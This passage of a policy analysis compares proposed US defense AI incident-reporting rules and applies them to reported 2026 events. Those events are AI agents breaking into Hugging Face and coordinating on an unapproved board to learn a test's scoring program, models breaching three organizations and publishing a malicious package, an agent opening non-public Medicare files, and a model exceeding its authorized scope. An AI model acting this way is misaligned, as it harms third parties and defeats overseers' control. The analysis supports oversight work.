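### One report for several authorities

After the hospital attack, Larkspur would have reported one theft to seven authorities: the Department of Defense, CISA, the EU's AI Office, one each in California and New York, and two in Illinois. If its shares were publicly traded, it might also have had to tell investors. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* warns that CIRCIA would apply in addition to the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rule and the Department's 72-hour rule.

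The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), a civilian bill on tracking AI incidents introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 21, 2026, could add to this list. It is easy to confuse with S. 5601, the military suppliers' bill that Senators Banks and Gillibrand introduced in September.

These reports would contain much of the same information. California's form requires only the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Larkspur could take nearly all of this from the longer report that S. 4656 would require. Getting each authority to accept a report written for another would be harder.

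CIRCIA offers the simplest solution. A company would not have to report to CISA if it had already reported substantially similar information, on a similar schedule, to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The first report under S. 4656 should meet the content and timing conditions for a theft of weights, so the Department and CISA would mainly need to sign an agreement. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

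The states also allow a federal report to take the place of their own, but on different conditions:

- **California** may accept a federal law whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. The law must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. S. 4656 has shorter deadlines than California, but its purpose is to protect the military, so the state could reasonably refuse.
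- **New York** has nearly the same test, with a 72-hour deadline to match. S. 4656 would allow seven days for deceptive behavior, so it would probably fail on that point. A developer that used a federal report would also have to send New York a copy at the same time.
- **Illinois** adds that the federal law must require independent audits. Illinois was the first state to require such audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The reporting section of S. 4656 does not include any, so it would not qualify.

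New York's copying rule would be awkward for military suppliers. A report to the Pentagon might describe a weakness that Larkspur hasn't fixed, or a model's role on a classified network. New York exempts these reports from its public records law, but the exemption doesn't entitle a state financial regulator to receive classified information. Larkspur would do better to write a separate, shorter report for New York.

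Using a federal report is also legally risky, because in all three states a developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal requirements violates state law as well. S. 4656 sets no fine of its own, but New York can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If New York accepted S. 4656 as equivalent, a report that reached the Pentagon a day late could cost Larkspur up to $1 million in New York, so its lawyers might prefer to keep filing separately with the state and the Pentagon.

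A disclosure to investors can't be combined with the other reports, because it is public. The company has four business days to file it after deciding that an incident is material, and it can leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The Attorney General can allow a delay for national security reasons.

A shared first page would save the most work on the confidential reports. It could list the date, the model, what happened and what the company has done so far, with a separate page for each authority's extra questions. CISA's updated form would be a good starting point for thefts and intrusions because it already covers malware, hacking techniques and insider threats. The form would need new questions about test conditions and failure rates to cover a model that deceives its developer.

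## The definitions applied to four events of 2026

None of the bills bound any company when these events took place. Senator Banks introduced S. 5601 only on September 29, a day after the last of the four became public. Real events are still a useful test because they include complications that invented ones leave out. The test assumes that each proposal had been law since January 2026, that the developer was a covered contractor, and that the Secretary's guidance did not narrow any category. The January date is generous, because even if Congress had enacted S. 4656 on June 2, the day Senator Gillibrand introduced it, the Department would have had until August 31 to add the reporting clause to older contracts.

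### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. An intruder attacked the company between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that a swarm of its AI agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills.

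OpenAI announced the next day that it was investigating with Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. On August 26, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

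Under S. 4656, the break-in fits category F, which lists "unauthorized autonomous action" among its examples of concerning behavior. OpenAI wanted the agents to hack, but it had not authorized them to attack another company. Category F has no exception for tests, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in by July 27, seven days from July 20.

The deadline would have been July 23 if category A also applied. In the U.S. Senate text, that category includes a model's autonomous attempt to "acquire unauthorized access to systems containing such model weights." The weights can belong to any AI model, and Hugging Face stores weights for many. Category A covers access to the system itself, whatever the model's motive, so it would apply if the servers the agents tried to enter held any weights. That would be true even if OpenAI argued that the agents were after the scoring program and that anyone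 can download most of the weights on the site. A company with three days to find out whether the servers held weights should assume that they did.

Although the break-in was public by July 21, that would not have relieved OpenAI of any duty to report it under category A, which has no exemption for earlier disclosure. Category F does exempt behavior "previously disclosed to the Department," and OpenAI might have argued that this left it nothing to report, but the exemption would not cover anything it had not yet made public. Isolated agents that find a way to coordinate are showing a different behavior from agents that break into a website, and a military that plans to run many agents at once may care more about the coordination. Once OpenAI knew about the coordination, it would have owed the Department that information, either as an update or as a new report.

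Lawmakers learned of the attack from a company's public statement, sooner than they might have from the official notice under S. 4656. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as a reason for it. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. If OpenAI had filed a 72-hour report on July 23, the Secretary of Defense would have had until July 30 to tell the armed services committees. But S. 4656 would have required facts that a company can leave out of a public statement, including the possible effect on military systems.

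S. 5601 would have required a report by July 23 if the attack presented an "acute national security risk," the test that The Vanguard USA quotes. The attack probably did, since OpenAI was still trying to contain the agents when it identified them. If the risk was not acute, the seven-day deadline in Vincent's account of the bill would probably have applied. That deadline runs from the discovery that an issue is material, and OpenAI probably recognized quickly that an attack on another company was material.

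The attack also fits the definition of a covered AI incident in the House Armed Services Committee text. That definition includes an event in which an AI system "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails" and one that causes unintended security harm, whether or not the harm falls on the Department. The obstacle to covering the attack is that the program is limited to the development, testing and use of AI systems "within the Department of Defense."

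Those last words could describe the activity, in which case a test on OpenAI's own computers is outside the program. They could instead describe the system, in which case a failure in that test could fall within the program whenever the Department uses the same model. Under that reading, the answer might depend on which model the Department had installed, because Lieu and Moran's statement named GPT-5.6 Sol, while Politico refers to two of OpenAI's most advanced models. The first, narrower reading is more likely because the rest of section 1501 is about fixing the Department's own systems. Moving "within the Department of Defense" next to "development" would confirm it.

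### Anthropic's models and three organizations

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during hacking tests it had misconfigured, dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had also produced a malicious software package on PyPI, the Python download site, and 15 systems ran it.

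If Anthropic had been a covered contractor, category F would again be the obvious category to consider first, but the faulty setup makes "unauthorized" harder to apply. If the testers told a model to attack a fictional company and the test mistakenly directed it to a real one, the model would have followed its instructions, and Anthropic could argue that the error was entirely human. That argument would fail if the model recognized that its target was real and continued the attack.

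Category E is simpler to apply, because a test environment that lets a model reach strangers' computers has a "failure of access controls," which could permit misuse of the model. Anthropic would have had the same seven days under either category, so it could have decided whether to report without first settling how much the model understood.

The break-ins could also be evidence of "materially increased capability for cyber offense," another example in category F. Asianet Newsable reports that, according to a statement by Lieu and Moran, the Department of Commerce used export controls to restrict access to Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, because their cyber abilities were so advanced. Commerce therefore already knew about those abilities. But S. 4656 exempts behavior already disclosed to "the Department," which means the Department of Defense, so telling Commerce would not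 satisfy the exemption.

Category C, on supply-chain compromise, covers the supply chain of the model or system the Department receives. A malicious package that harms other people's computers does not necessarily affect that supply chain. If one of the 15 systems belonged to another AI supplier that used it to prepare software for the Department, that supplier might have had to report under category C. Anthropic's duty would still have come from category E or F.

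A report filed on July 30 would have been on time only if Anthropic had discovered the reportable problem on July 23 or later. The company certainly knew about the problem by July 30, so the deadline was August 6 at the latest.

S. 5601 is harder to apply. The break-ins would go in the standing file as "concerning" behavior, and the seven-day deadline that Vincent describes would apply if they were material. Whether they presented an acute risk depends on what the models could reach inside the three organizations and whether they still had access. The result under section 1501 is the same as for Hugging Face, because the tests were Anthropic's own.

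### The same conduct without a defense contract

These conclusions hold only if Anthropic was a covered contractor. S. 4656 applies to a company that "develops or provides" a frontier model to the Department "under a covered contract." The Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 and left it out of the May agreements. Anthropic's 2025 award was a two-year contract, but the Department may have ended it early. If so, Anthropic would have had no reporting clause and no duty to report. OpenAI, which was included in the May agreements, would have had to report a similar failure ten days earlier.

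The Department can reasonably demand less from a company whose models it does not use, since that company's faulty tests do not directly endanger military systems. But without that company's report, the Department would also have learned less about OpenAI. Both companies ran hacking tests that reached real targets. Two reports would have suggested a common weakness in how developers isolate such tests, while one could look like a single company's mistake.

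S. 5601 might still have covered Anthropic. According to The Vanguard USA, the bill applies to a company that "has entered, or seeks to enter" contracts worth at least $100 million. "Has entered" could include the 2025 award, which had a $200 million ceiling, even after the work had stopped. But a court might find it odd for a company to keep certifying its security every 90 days to a customer that had dropped it, and might read the words to mean current contracts. Either way, if Anthropic later bid for enough new work, it would have to describe past incidents in the file accompanying its bid.

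S. 4656 could also have required another company to report on Anthropic's models. A covered contractor must report incidents relating to any model it has "hosted," and Amazon Web Services, which is on the May list, offers Claude models to its commercial customers. If Amazon also provided a designated frontier model to the Department, a literal reading would require it to report the July 30 disclosure by August 6. Amazon would have known little more than what Anthropic had published, while Anthropic, which had the logs, would have had no duty to report.

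The AI Kill Switch Act would avoid this result because its coverage does not depend on the customer. Asianet Newsable, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that it would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. According to Politico, those companies would have to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly qualify, regardless of the Pentagon's view of them. The bill would also allow civil penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations.

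### Files on an Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

Under S. 4656, a seven-day report would have been due before that date, whichever day in August OpenAI learned of it:

| OpenAI learned of the access | Seven-day report due | Time from that deadline to September 10 |
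|---|---|---|
| August 1, the earliest possible date | August 8 | 33 days |
| August 31, the latest possible date | September 7 | 3 days |

OpenAI's best reply would be that it could learn of the access before discovering a problem. Under the reasonable-person test, the seven days start only once the behavior looks likely to be material. An engineer might see in August that an agent had visited a health portal, but not establish until September that the files were not public. A report on September 10 would be on time only if the behavior first looked likely to be material on September 3 or later. By Vincent's account, S. 5601 would give a company more room to delay reporting, because the company could try to finish an internal review before finding the issue material.

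Whether OpenAI had anything to report under S. 4656 depends on category F. Category A is unlikely to apply because a health portal is unlikely to hold model weights. Opening non-public files without permission is a plain example of "unauthorized autonomous action," unless a user entitled to see the files had sent the agent to get them. A portal's failure to lock the files would make them easier to open but would not by itself authorize the access.

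OpenAI could then argue that the files belonged to a foreign civilian program and posed no significant risk to US national security or to the Department. This argument is stronger here than for Hugging Face, because category F may require such a risk for every example on its list. But the danger to the Department comes from the agent, not the Australian files. An agent that ignores the limits on one government's portal may ignore them on another's, including one that holds the medical records of American service members. If the Department used or planned to use the same agent, a reasonable person would want the Department to know about the incident. If the agent ran on an old model that no military user would ever use, OpenAI would have a fair case for not reporting.

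The notice of September 10 would not have satisfied a US defense contract, because S. 4656 requires a report to the Pentagon. That report would also need different information. Australia needed to know which files the agent had opened, to secure them and decide whether to warn patients. The Pentagon would need to know which model was involved, what instructions it had, and whether the military's own agents could do the same thing.

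S. 4656 would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A company must state in its report to the Pentagon whether it has told "any other Federal department or agency," which leaves out foreign governments. OpenAI could have filed a complete report on time in August without disclosing whether the owner of the files knew. Adding "and any affected party" to that item would let the Pentagon see whether a company had warned the victim. The existing cyber clause, 252.204-7012, would not have applied, because an Australian health portal is not a contractor's system holding US defense information.

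The event was probably not an acute national security risk under S. 5601, so the 72-hour deadline would not have applied. OpenAI would have had to consider the seven-day deadline and add the behavior to its standing file if it counted as concerning. Section 1501 would probably not apply because, although the agent seems to have gone outside its approved limits, which fits the definition of an incident, it did so on a system unconnected to the Department.

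### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal published its story on September 28. The event has no known victim.

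S. 4656's reporting clause covers any model "developed" by the contractor, so it would apply even though OpenAI never released the model or supplied it to the military. A model that exceeds its authorized scope closely matches category F's "unauthorized autonomous action." OpenAI would also struggle to argue that no reasonable person would consider the behavior material, since it was serious enough to stop a release. The seven days would have started when testers found the behavior, which must have been before OpenAI decided to shelve the model. The deadline would therefore have been no later than October 5, a week after the news story, and probably earlier.

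The story itself would not have exempted OpenAI, because knowing that a model went outside its scope is not the same as knowing what it did or how often.

Another section of the House text, Section 1512, helps explain why the Department needs a report about a model that its developer has decided not to release. It would set a goal of putting new AI systems on the Department's shared AI platforms within 30 days after they become public. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-October, military users might have had it by mid-November. On that schedule, a report from the developer's own tests could be the Department's best chance to find a problem before the model arrives. A report became less urgent once OpenAI shelved the release, but it could still be useful if OpenAI later repaired the model or built another one from it.

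According to Vincent, S. 5601 would require companies to disclose "concerning" behavior, but neither published account establishes whether this includes models the Department has never used. The behavior could belong in the standing file. A model that nobody outside the company can use is unlikely to present an acute risk unless someone steals it.

The event clearly falls outside Section 1501 if the Department never had the model. It would otherwise fit the definition of an incident well, because the definition includes behavior that "could have resulted in significant unintended operational, safety, or security harm" under reasonably foreseeable circumstances. Such behavior can count even in a test, since only the part of the definition on degraded missions requires a "real-world or operationally representative environment." If the Department had tested an early copy on its own network and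 seen the same behavior, the event would have fallen within the program, and the Secretary would have had to require a prompt report.

### Results

In the table, "uncertain" means the answer depends on disputed wording or on facts that could change the result. The developer is assumed to be a covered contractor in every row except the one on Anthropic without a current contract.

| Event | S. 4656 | S. 5601 | House section 1501 |
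|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Yes, under F by July 27. Uncertain whether A also applied, with a deadline of July 23 | Probably, by July 23. Uncertain whether the risk was acute | Probably not. Uncertain what "within the Department" describes |
| Anthropic models enter three organizations | Probably, under E or F, by August 6 at the latest | Probably, in the standing file. Uncertain which deadline applied | Probably not, for the same reason |
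| The same event, if Anthropic had no current contract | No duty on Anthropic. Uncertain whether a company hosting its models had to report | Uncertain whether the 2025 award still counted | No |
| OpenAI agent opens Australian Medicare files | Probably, under F, between August 8 and September 7. Uncertain whether the risk was significant and when OpenAI recognized the problem | Uncertain. Probably no 72-hour report | Probably not |
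| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Very probably, under F, by October 5 at the latest | Uncertain whether it covers a model the Department never used | No, unless the Department was testing the model itself |

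## Broad or narrow reporting triggers

S. 4656 would probably have required a covered contractor to report all four events, and section 1501 would probably have required it to report none. But the wording in S. 4656 that covers an attack by 700 agents also covers deleted phishing emails and garbled web pages. A broad trigger covers many kinds of event at an early stage, while a narrow one covers only events that are already clearly serious. The choice depends on whether it is worse to read too many reports or to miss an important one.

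### The case for a broad trigger

An early report is most useful when the Department can still act on it. Suppose an unfamiliar account lists the files on a storage server at Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, in January, and copies a checkpoint from the same server in March. Under a broad trigger, the Department could hear about the listing in January and then postpone Larkspur's next update or look for the same account on its own networks. A narrow trigger would delay the first report until after the theft.

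Most strange logins lead nowhere, and Larkspur's security team can investigate them faster than the Pentagon can. These are good reasons not to require a report when Larkspur can do all the necessary work itself, but they are weaker when the military is about to install a model from the affected server, because only the Pentagon can decide to wait.

Reports from several suppliers could also reveal a pattern that no single company can see. Suppose a recruiter offers consulting work to one engineer at each of three AI companies and asks each engineer how their company stores its model weights. Each company might dismiss the approach as clumsy networking, but an official with all three reports would see that the same recruiter had asked the same question at all three.

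Companies can already exchange some warnings voluntarily. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some legal liability when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or the government. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the law's authorities run until December 11, 2026, and the House defense bill would extend them through 2035. The law deals with cyber threats, so even if extended, it might not cover a recruiter's questions or a model that has started to hide its mistakes.

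A third reason for a broad trigger is that a narrow one leaves the company to judge how much its own incidents matter. If Larkspur has to report only "serious" tampering, its own staff decide what is serious, and the company could lose a contract over their answer. Broad wording still requires some judgment, since someone must decide whether 12 garbled pages count as "corruption." But a rule that depends on a fact, such as whether anyone changed a file without permission, leaves less room for wishful thinking than one that depends on importance. Auditors can also check compliance with a fact-based rule more easily.

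### The case for a narrow trigger

Every report takes time to handle, and S. 4656 would require a notice to Congress for each covered incident. If suppliers reported 300 covered incidents a year, Congress would receive almost six notices a week. The bill authorizes no extra money or staff to read the reports. It would require the Secretary to brief the armed services committees on "resource or organizational issues," but the briefing would not be due until 240 days after enactment, when suppliers could already have been reporting for months.

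The fiscal year 2026 defense act created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for advanced AI, but gave it no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, warn that busy officials may delegate the work and produce a report that merely satisfies Congress. Without more staff, an office that receives hundreds of incident reports on top of its existing duties could likewise treat reviewing them as a formality.

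Good sorting would reduce the work of reviewing reports, and S. 4656 could borrow the three response levels in section 1501. But sorting wouldn't eliminate that work, because an official has to read at least part of each report to sort it.

A broad trigger would burden companies too, because in the first 72 hours after an intrusion, the engineers who understand it best are also the ones trying to stop it. A supporter could fairly point out that S. 4656 requires only what the company knows so far, and that a company with billions of dollars for research can afford someone to write it down. That argument works for one report, but it is less convincing if the same team has to assess every accidental change to every dataset the company owns.

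A broad trigger would also put descriptions of weaknesses at all the major suppliers into one set of files. An intruder who gained access to those files could quickly learn what might take years to discover one company at a time. The Department could reduce this danger by letting first reports omit the technical steps needed to exploit a flaw and asking for those steps through a more secure channel. Sending each report to fewer offices would also help.

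The last argument for a narrow trigger is that companies may avoid looking for things they would have to report under a broad one. But a narrow trigger can discourage them from investigating what they find. If Larkspur must report an altered checkpoint only when the change is dangerous, it has a reason to fix the file without finding out what the change would have done.

Narrow rules can also exclude the wrong systems. Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires the Department to assess its "major" AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, excluding systems still in research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A reporting rule with the same threshold would exclude a model that 40 planners use to prepare for a war but cover a tool that summarizes emails for a thousand people.

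### What sponsors, industry and lawyers have said

Little commentary has been published on the seven categories of S. 4656. The sponsors have mostly argued that the Pentagon needs to know more, without discussing what limits reporting should have. Senator Banks has described the aim in very broad terms. According to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he cited defense bill language that would require AI contractors to report "potential insider threats," and raised particular concerns about Chinese nationals working at US AI labs.

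A duty to report potential threats applies much earlier than a duty to report attempts. If companies took "potential threat" to include employees of a certain nationality, they would send the Department reports about people who had done nothing wrong. Those reports would give the Department very little information about an actual theft and would expose the companies to discrimination claims. Category B of S. 4656 is narrower on this point because it requires an attempt.

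The clearest legal criticism concerns section 1501, whose definitions Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* calls "incredibly broad." The firm notes that they cover "harms" the text does not define, but also that no federal program yet monitors AI incidents comprehensively. The Department may need such a program and still need a clearer list of what it covers.

Industry groups have said more about the conditions for sharing information than about what should trigger an AI incident report. On November 1, 35 business associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance, wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees in support of the 2015 information-sharing law. MeriTalk quotes their argument that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty" the law provides. The letter concerns voluntary warnings and doesn't show that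 the associations oppose a reporting duty, but it suggests that legal protection may affect how quickly companies report incidents, whatever the trigger.

The Department's contractors have recently complained about the cost of security rules. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference that more than half of those who commented on its cybersecurity certification program supported the decision to pause and reform it. She said the program had hit small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard," as Harper reports. Those complaints concern certification, and the AI bills focus on some of the world's largest companies. The complaints are more relevant to a small firm that qualifies under S. 5601 only because it builds on a large developer's model.

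The Secretary's view on speed matters too, because he would write the guidance. Under Section 1513 of the 2026 act, the Department must already weigh the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI against the benefits of better security. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this requirement with a January 2026 strategy memo in which Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. An official who held that view could use the guidance to make a broad trigger much narrower.

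### Evidence from older reporting systems

The Department has had trouble keeping complete records of ordinary cyber incidents. In its November 2022 report *DOD Cybersecurity*, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, counted more than 12,000 incidents at the Department since 2015. The auditors found that the Department's reporting system often contained incomplete information and that the Department couldn't always show it had told the appropriate leaders about critical incidents. One cause was that the Department had not made any organization responsible for ensuring proper reporting.

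These failures happened inside the Department, which already had rules and a system for reporting, so wider definitions would not have fixed them. The same audit found that officials had not decided whether to share certain incidents at contractors with everyone who needed to know. The bill could face a similar problem because it sends each report to many offices but sets no deadline for sending it.

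The audit is weaker evidence of how many incidents contractors fail to report. Auditors can find a missing field in a record, but the Department has no record of an incident that a company never reported. The audit also predates the military's use of frontier models. It supports giving one official the job of following up on AI reports, but Congress can't use it to estimate how many AI incidents a broad trigger would reveal.

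Better cost figures are available for CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. CISA, the agency in charge, estimated in its April 2024 proposal that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years. It put the total cost at $2.6 billion. Companies would pay about $1.4 billion of that, and the federal government about $1.2 billion.

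CISA expected companies to spend the most on learning what the rule required, which even an organization that never has an incident must do. Dividing the companies' share by the number of reports, which gives about $6,650 per report, is therefore misleading. The cost per organization is about $4,400 over the whole period. S. 4656 would cover far fewer companies, perhaps a dozen or so at first, so the total cost of reading the rule would be small. Each report could cost more, because working out whether someone has poisoned a dataset takes more effort than confirming that a server is down.

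Business groups, and some of the lawmakers who had worked on CIRCIA, objected that the proposal covered too many organizations and incidents. Part of the problem was that the rule could cover a large company in a critical sector even if the company did nothing critical itself. S. 4656 has a similar weakness where it extends from one designated model to everything a company develops or hosts. CISA made its estimates before the rule took effect, so they show what the agency expected rather than what companies did.

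Voluntary reporting has worked on a large scale in aviation. Since 1976, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports of mistakes and close calls from pilots, controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, pays for the system but doesn't receive the names of the people who report. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation. Crimes and accidents don't qualify for this protection.

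Aviation shows that people will report many near misses to an organization that doesn't punish them. But the reports can't show how common a problem is, because some people report and others don't. NASA's reporting system would be harder to copy in AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so NASA can remove a name and still publish a useful account. If only three companies supply models for a classified network, removing a company's name may not hide much. An aircraft type also stays in service for decades, but a developer may replace an AI model within months, making the lesson out of date.

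### Research on AI incident reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. It distinguishes between the type of incident a system covers and how far the risk has developed (hazard, near miss or actual harm). It also discusses mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts of the same design.

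That separation helps with the military bills because they can be broad in two different ways. S. 4656 covers many types of event, and in several categories it applies before any harm occurs. Section 1501 also includes near misses, but it narrowly limits whose AI systems count. Congress could therefore keep an early trigger for a few important assets, such as model weights, and require reports about less important ones only after actual damage.

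*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) focuses on the information investigators need to explain an incident. An agent may cause an incident because of how its developer built it, because of something in its surroundings, such as a hidden instruction in a web page, or because it misunderstood the request. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. A broad trigger that produced hundreds of reports without logs could leave the Department unable to tell why so many agents had misbehaved.

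Both papers are conceptual, so neither measures how AI companies behave under different triggers. No frontier developer has been under a mandatory duty like the one in S. 4656 for long, so the effect on testing is still a prediction. Congress could learn more by requiring the Department to publish how many reports each category produced in its first year and how many led to action. Section 1501 would already require yearly totals, though not a count of useful reports by category.

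### A worked example with 1,000 alerts

The choice between broad and narrow triggers depends on how much harm a missed incident would do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Department's AI suppliers get 1,000 alerts in a year, of which 10 are serious incidents and 990 are harmless.

The broad trigger requires reports of nine serious incidents and 291 harmless alerts. The narrow trigger requires reports of six serious incidents and 24 harmless alerts. The Department spends eight hours reviewing each report, at $150 an hour.

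| | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 300 | 30 |
| Serious incidents reported | 9 | 6 |
| Serious incidents missed | 1 | 4 |
| Review hours | 2,400 | 240 |
| Cost of review | $360,000 | $36,000 |
| Total cost if each miss costs $50,000 | $410,000 | $236,000 |
| Total cost if each miss costs $108,000 | $468,000 | $468,000 |
| Total cost if each miss costs $1 million | $1,360,000 | $4,036,000 |

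The broad trigger finds three more serious incidents for an extra $324,000, or $108,000 each, so it is better only if a missed incident costs more than that. Adding 12 hours of a company's time to prepare each report, at the same hourly rate, raises the break-even point to $270,000.

A stolen frontier model may be worth billions of dollars, but that alone doesn't justify a broad trigger, because the cost of a miss in this calculation is only the harm that a report would have prevented. If thieves have already copied the weights, a report can't undo the theft. Suppose a theft would cause $20 million of damage to the military and a prompt report would have a 1 percent chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of the report is then $200,000, which is above the first break-even point but below the second.

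The result also depends on how many reports the Department can read. If it has only 1,200 hours for review, it can read all 30 reports under the narrow trigger but only half of the 300 under the broad one. If reviewers take them in random order, they will find on average 4.5 of the nine serious incidents under the broad trigger, compared with six under the narrow one. Reviewers could instead spend half an hour on each of the 300 reports to decide which to read first. This would take 150 hours and leave enough time to read 131 of them properly. If the sort puts eight of the nine serious incidents in that group, reviewers will find two more under the broad trigger than under the narrow one.

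Avoidance could also reverse the result. The broad trigger produces a report for 90 percent of the serious incidents that companies find, and the narrow one for 60 percent. If companies searched less under the broad trigger and found only six of the ten incidents, the Department would hear about five or six, no more than under the narrow trigger. In this example, the broad trigger produces more reports only if the number of serious incidents found falls by less than a third.

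### Different deadlines and tests for attempts

Congress could set more than one reporting trigger, with deadlines based on severity. S. 4656 already has two deadlines, but they depend on the type of event. A developer would have to report brief unauthorized access to an obsolete chatbot's weights within 72 hours, but could take a week to report a backdoor in a model the military uses every day. To fix that mismatch, Congress could allow 24 hours for an attack still in progress against a model in military use, 72 hours for other serious incidents and 30 days for minor ones.

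A company may not know at first how severe an incident is, so the rule could apply the shorter deadline until the company has evidence that the incident qualifies for the longer one. Different deadlines would make urgent reports easier to spot, but they wouldn't reduce the total number of reports.

A materiality test for attempts would reduce the number of reports, particularly of the phishing emails that category B covers. Congress could require a report only if an attempt got past at least one security control, was aimed directly at model weights or a military system, or used a method the company had not seen before. If Larkspur traced 400 ordinary phishing emails to one service and its filters stopped 397, it would report only the three that reached employees and fooled them.

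With the same test, Congress could add failed attempts to category D, which now covers only completed changes, without requiring a report each time an employee mistypes a password.

### Better examples in the guidance

S. 4656 would require the Secretary's guidance to include "illustrative examples." The most useful ones would come in pairs that differ by a single fact. In one example, an engineer at Larkspur changes a system prompt without approval to correct a date format. In the other, also without approval, she removes an instruction that stops the model from inventing missing maintenance records. The guidance would explain why only the second change needs to be reported promptly.

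Paired examples would reduce uncertainty and make suppliers' reports easier to compare. They would also limit a company's freedom to judge its own case, since it would have to explain why its incident was more like the harmless example. But category D, as written, also covers the date correction, so Congress would need to add a materiality test to that category before the guidance could safely exclude the correction. The Secretary would also have to add pairs as companies found new kinds of failure.

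### Grouped reports of minor events

Congress could let companies list minor events once a month instead of excluding them from reporting. Each entry might give only the date, the model, the type of event and whether the company had fixed the problem. This would reduce the number of trivial reports while keeping the information needed to spot patterns.

In the invented example, the Department would receive the same 30 full reports as under the narrow trigger, plus a monthly list of the other 270 events. At 15 minutes per entry, reading the list would take 67.5 hours over the year. Three entries would be serious incidents that looked minor. If the reader noticed two of them and spent eight hours on a full report of each, the Department would find eight of the ten serious incidents in 323.5 hours, including the time spent on the original 30 reports. Under the broad trigger, it would find nine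 but spend 2,400 hours.

Finding that last incident would take about 2,077 extra hours, or roughly $311,000. The grouped design is therefore better than the full broad trigger unless missing an incident would cost more than that. Its weakness is that a serious incident could sit on a list for up to a month. Congress would also have to change the rule on notices, or the Secretary might still have to send the committees a separate notice for every line on the list.

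Companies might try to avoid attention by putting a serious event on the list. Random checks would probably miss it. If officials examined 20 of the 270 entries at random, they would have about a 21 percent chance of including any of the three serious incidents. They would do better to choose entries that mention weights or models in military use, or that describe a method another supplier has also reported.

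### Protected reports of near misses

A company has little to gain by voluntarily reporting a near miss to the official who manages its contract. Section 1501 partly addresses this problem. Under the House Armed Services Committee text, the Department would have to draw on established safety reporting programs and "emphasize non-punitive reporting." The official in charge would also issue alerts and recommendations, so a company that reported a problem might get useful warnings in return.

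S. 4656 could adopt this approach and, as aviation does, separate the office that receives a report from the one that can punish the sender. Larkspur could report a near miss to the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, which would remove the company's name before warning other suppliers. Because there are so few suppliers, the center might also have to leave out the model's design or wait until several companies had reported similar problems. Waiting would make sense for a general lesson but not for a flaw that others needed to fix that day.

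The protection shouldn't cover a completed theft, deliberate sabotage or an incident the company had hidden until an investigator was about to find it. It also shouldn't replace mandatory reporting of serious incidents, because the company with the most to hide would be the least likely to report voluntarily.

Congress could also set one trigger for reporting and a higher one for government action. A civilian proposal, the U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), seems to take that approach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, identifies four triggers for a "critical safety incident." Three require no harm: unauthorized access to weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test meant to provoke deception. The commentary interprets loss of control as including any model that breaks out of its test environment, but argues that the government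 could still act only on large events. Elsewhere, the bill uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage as the state laws.

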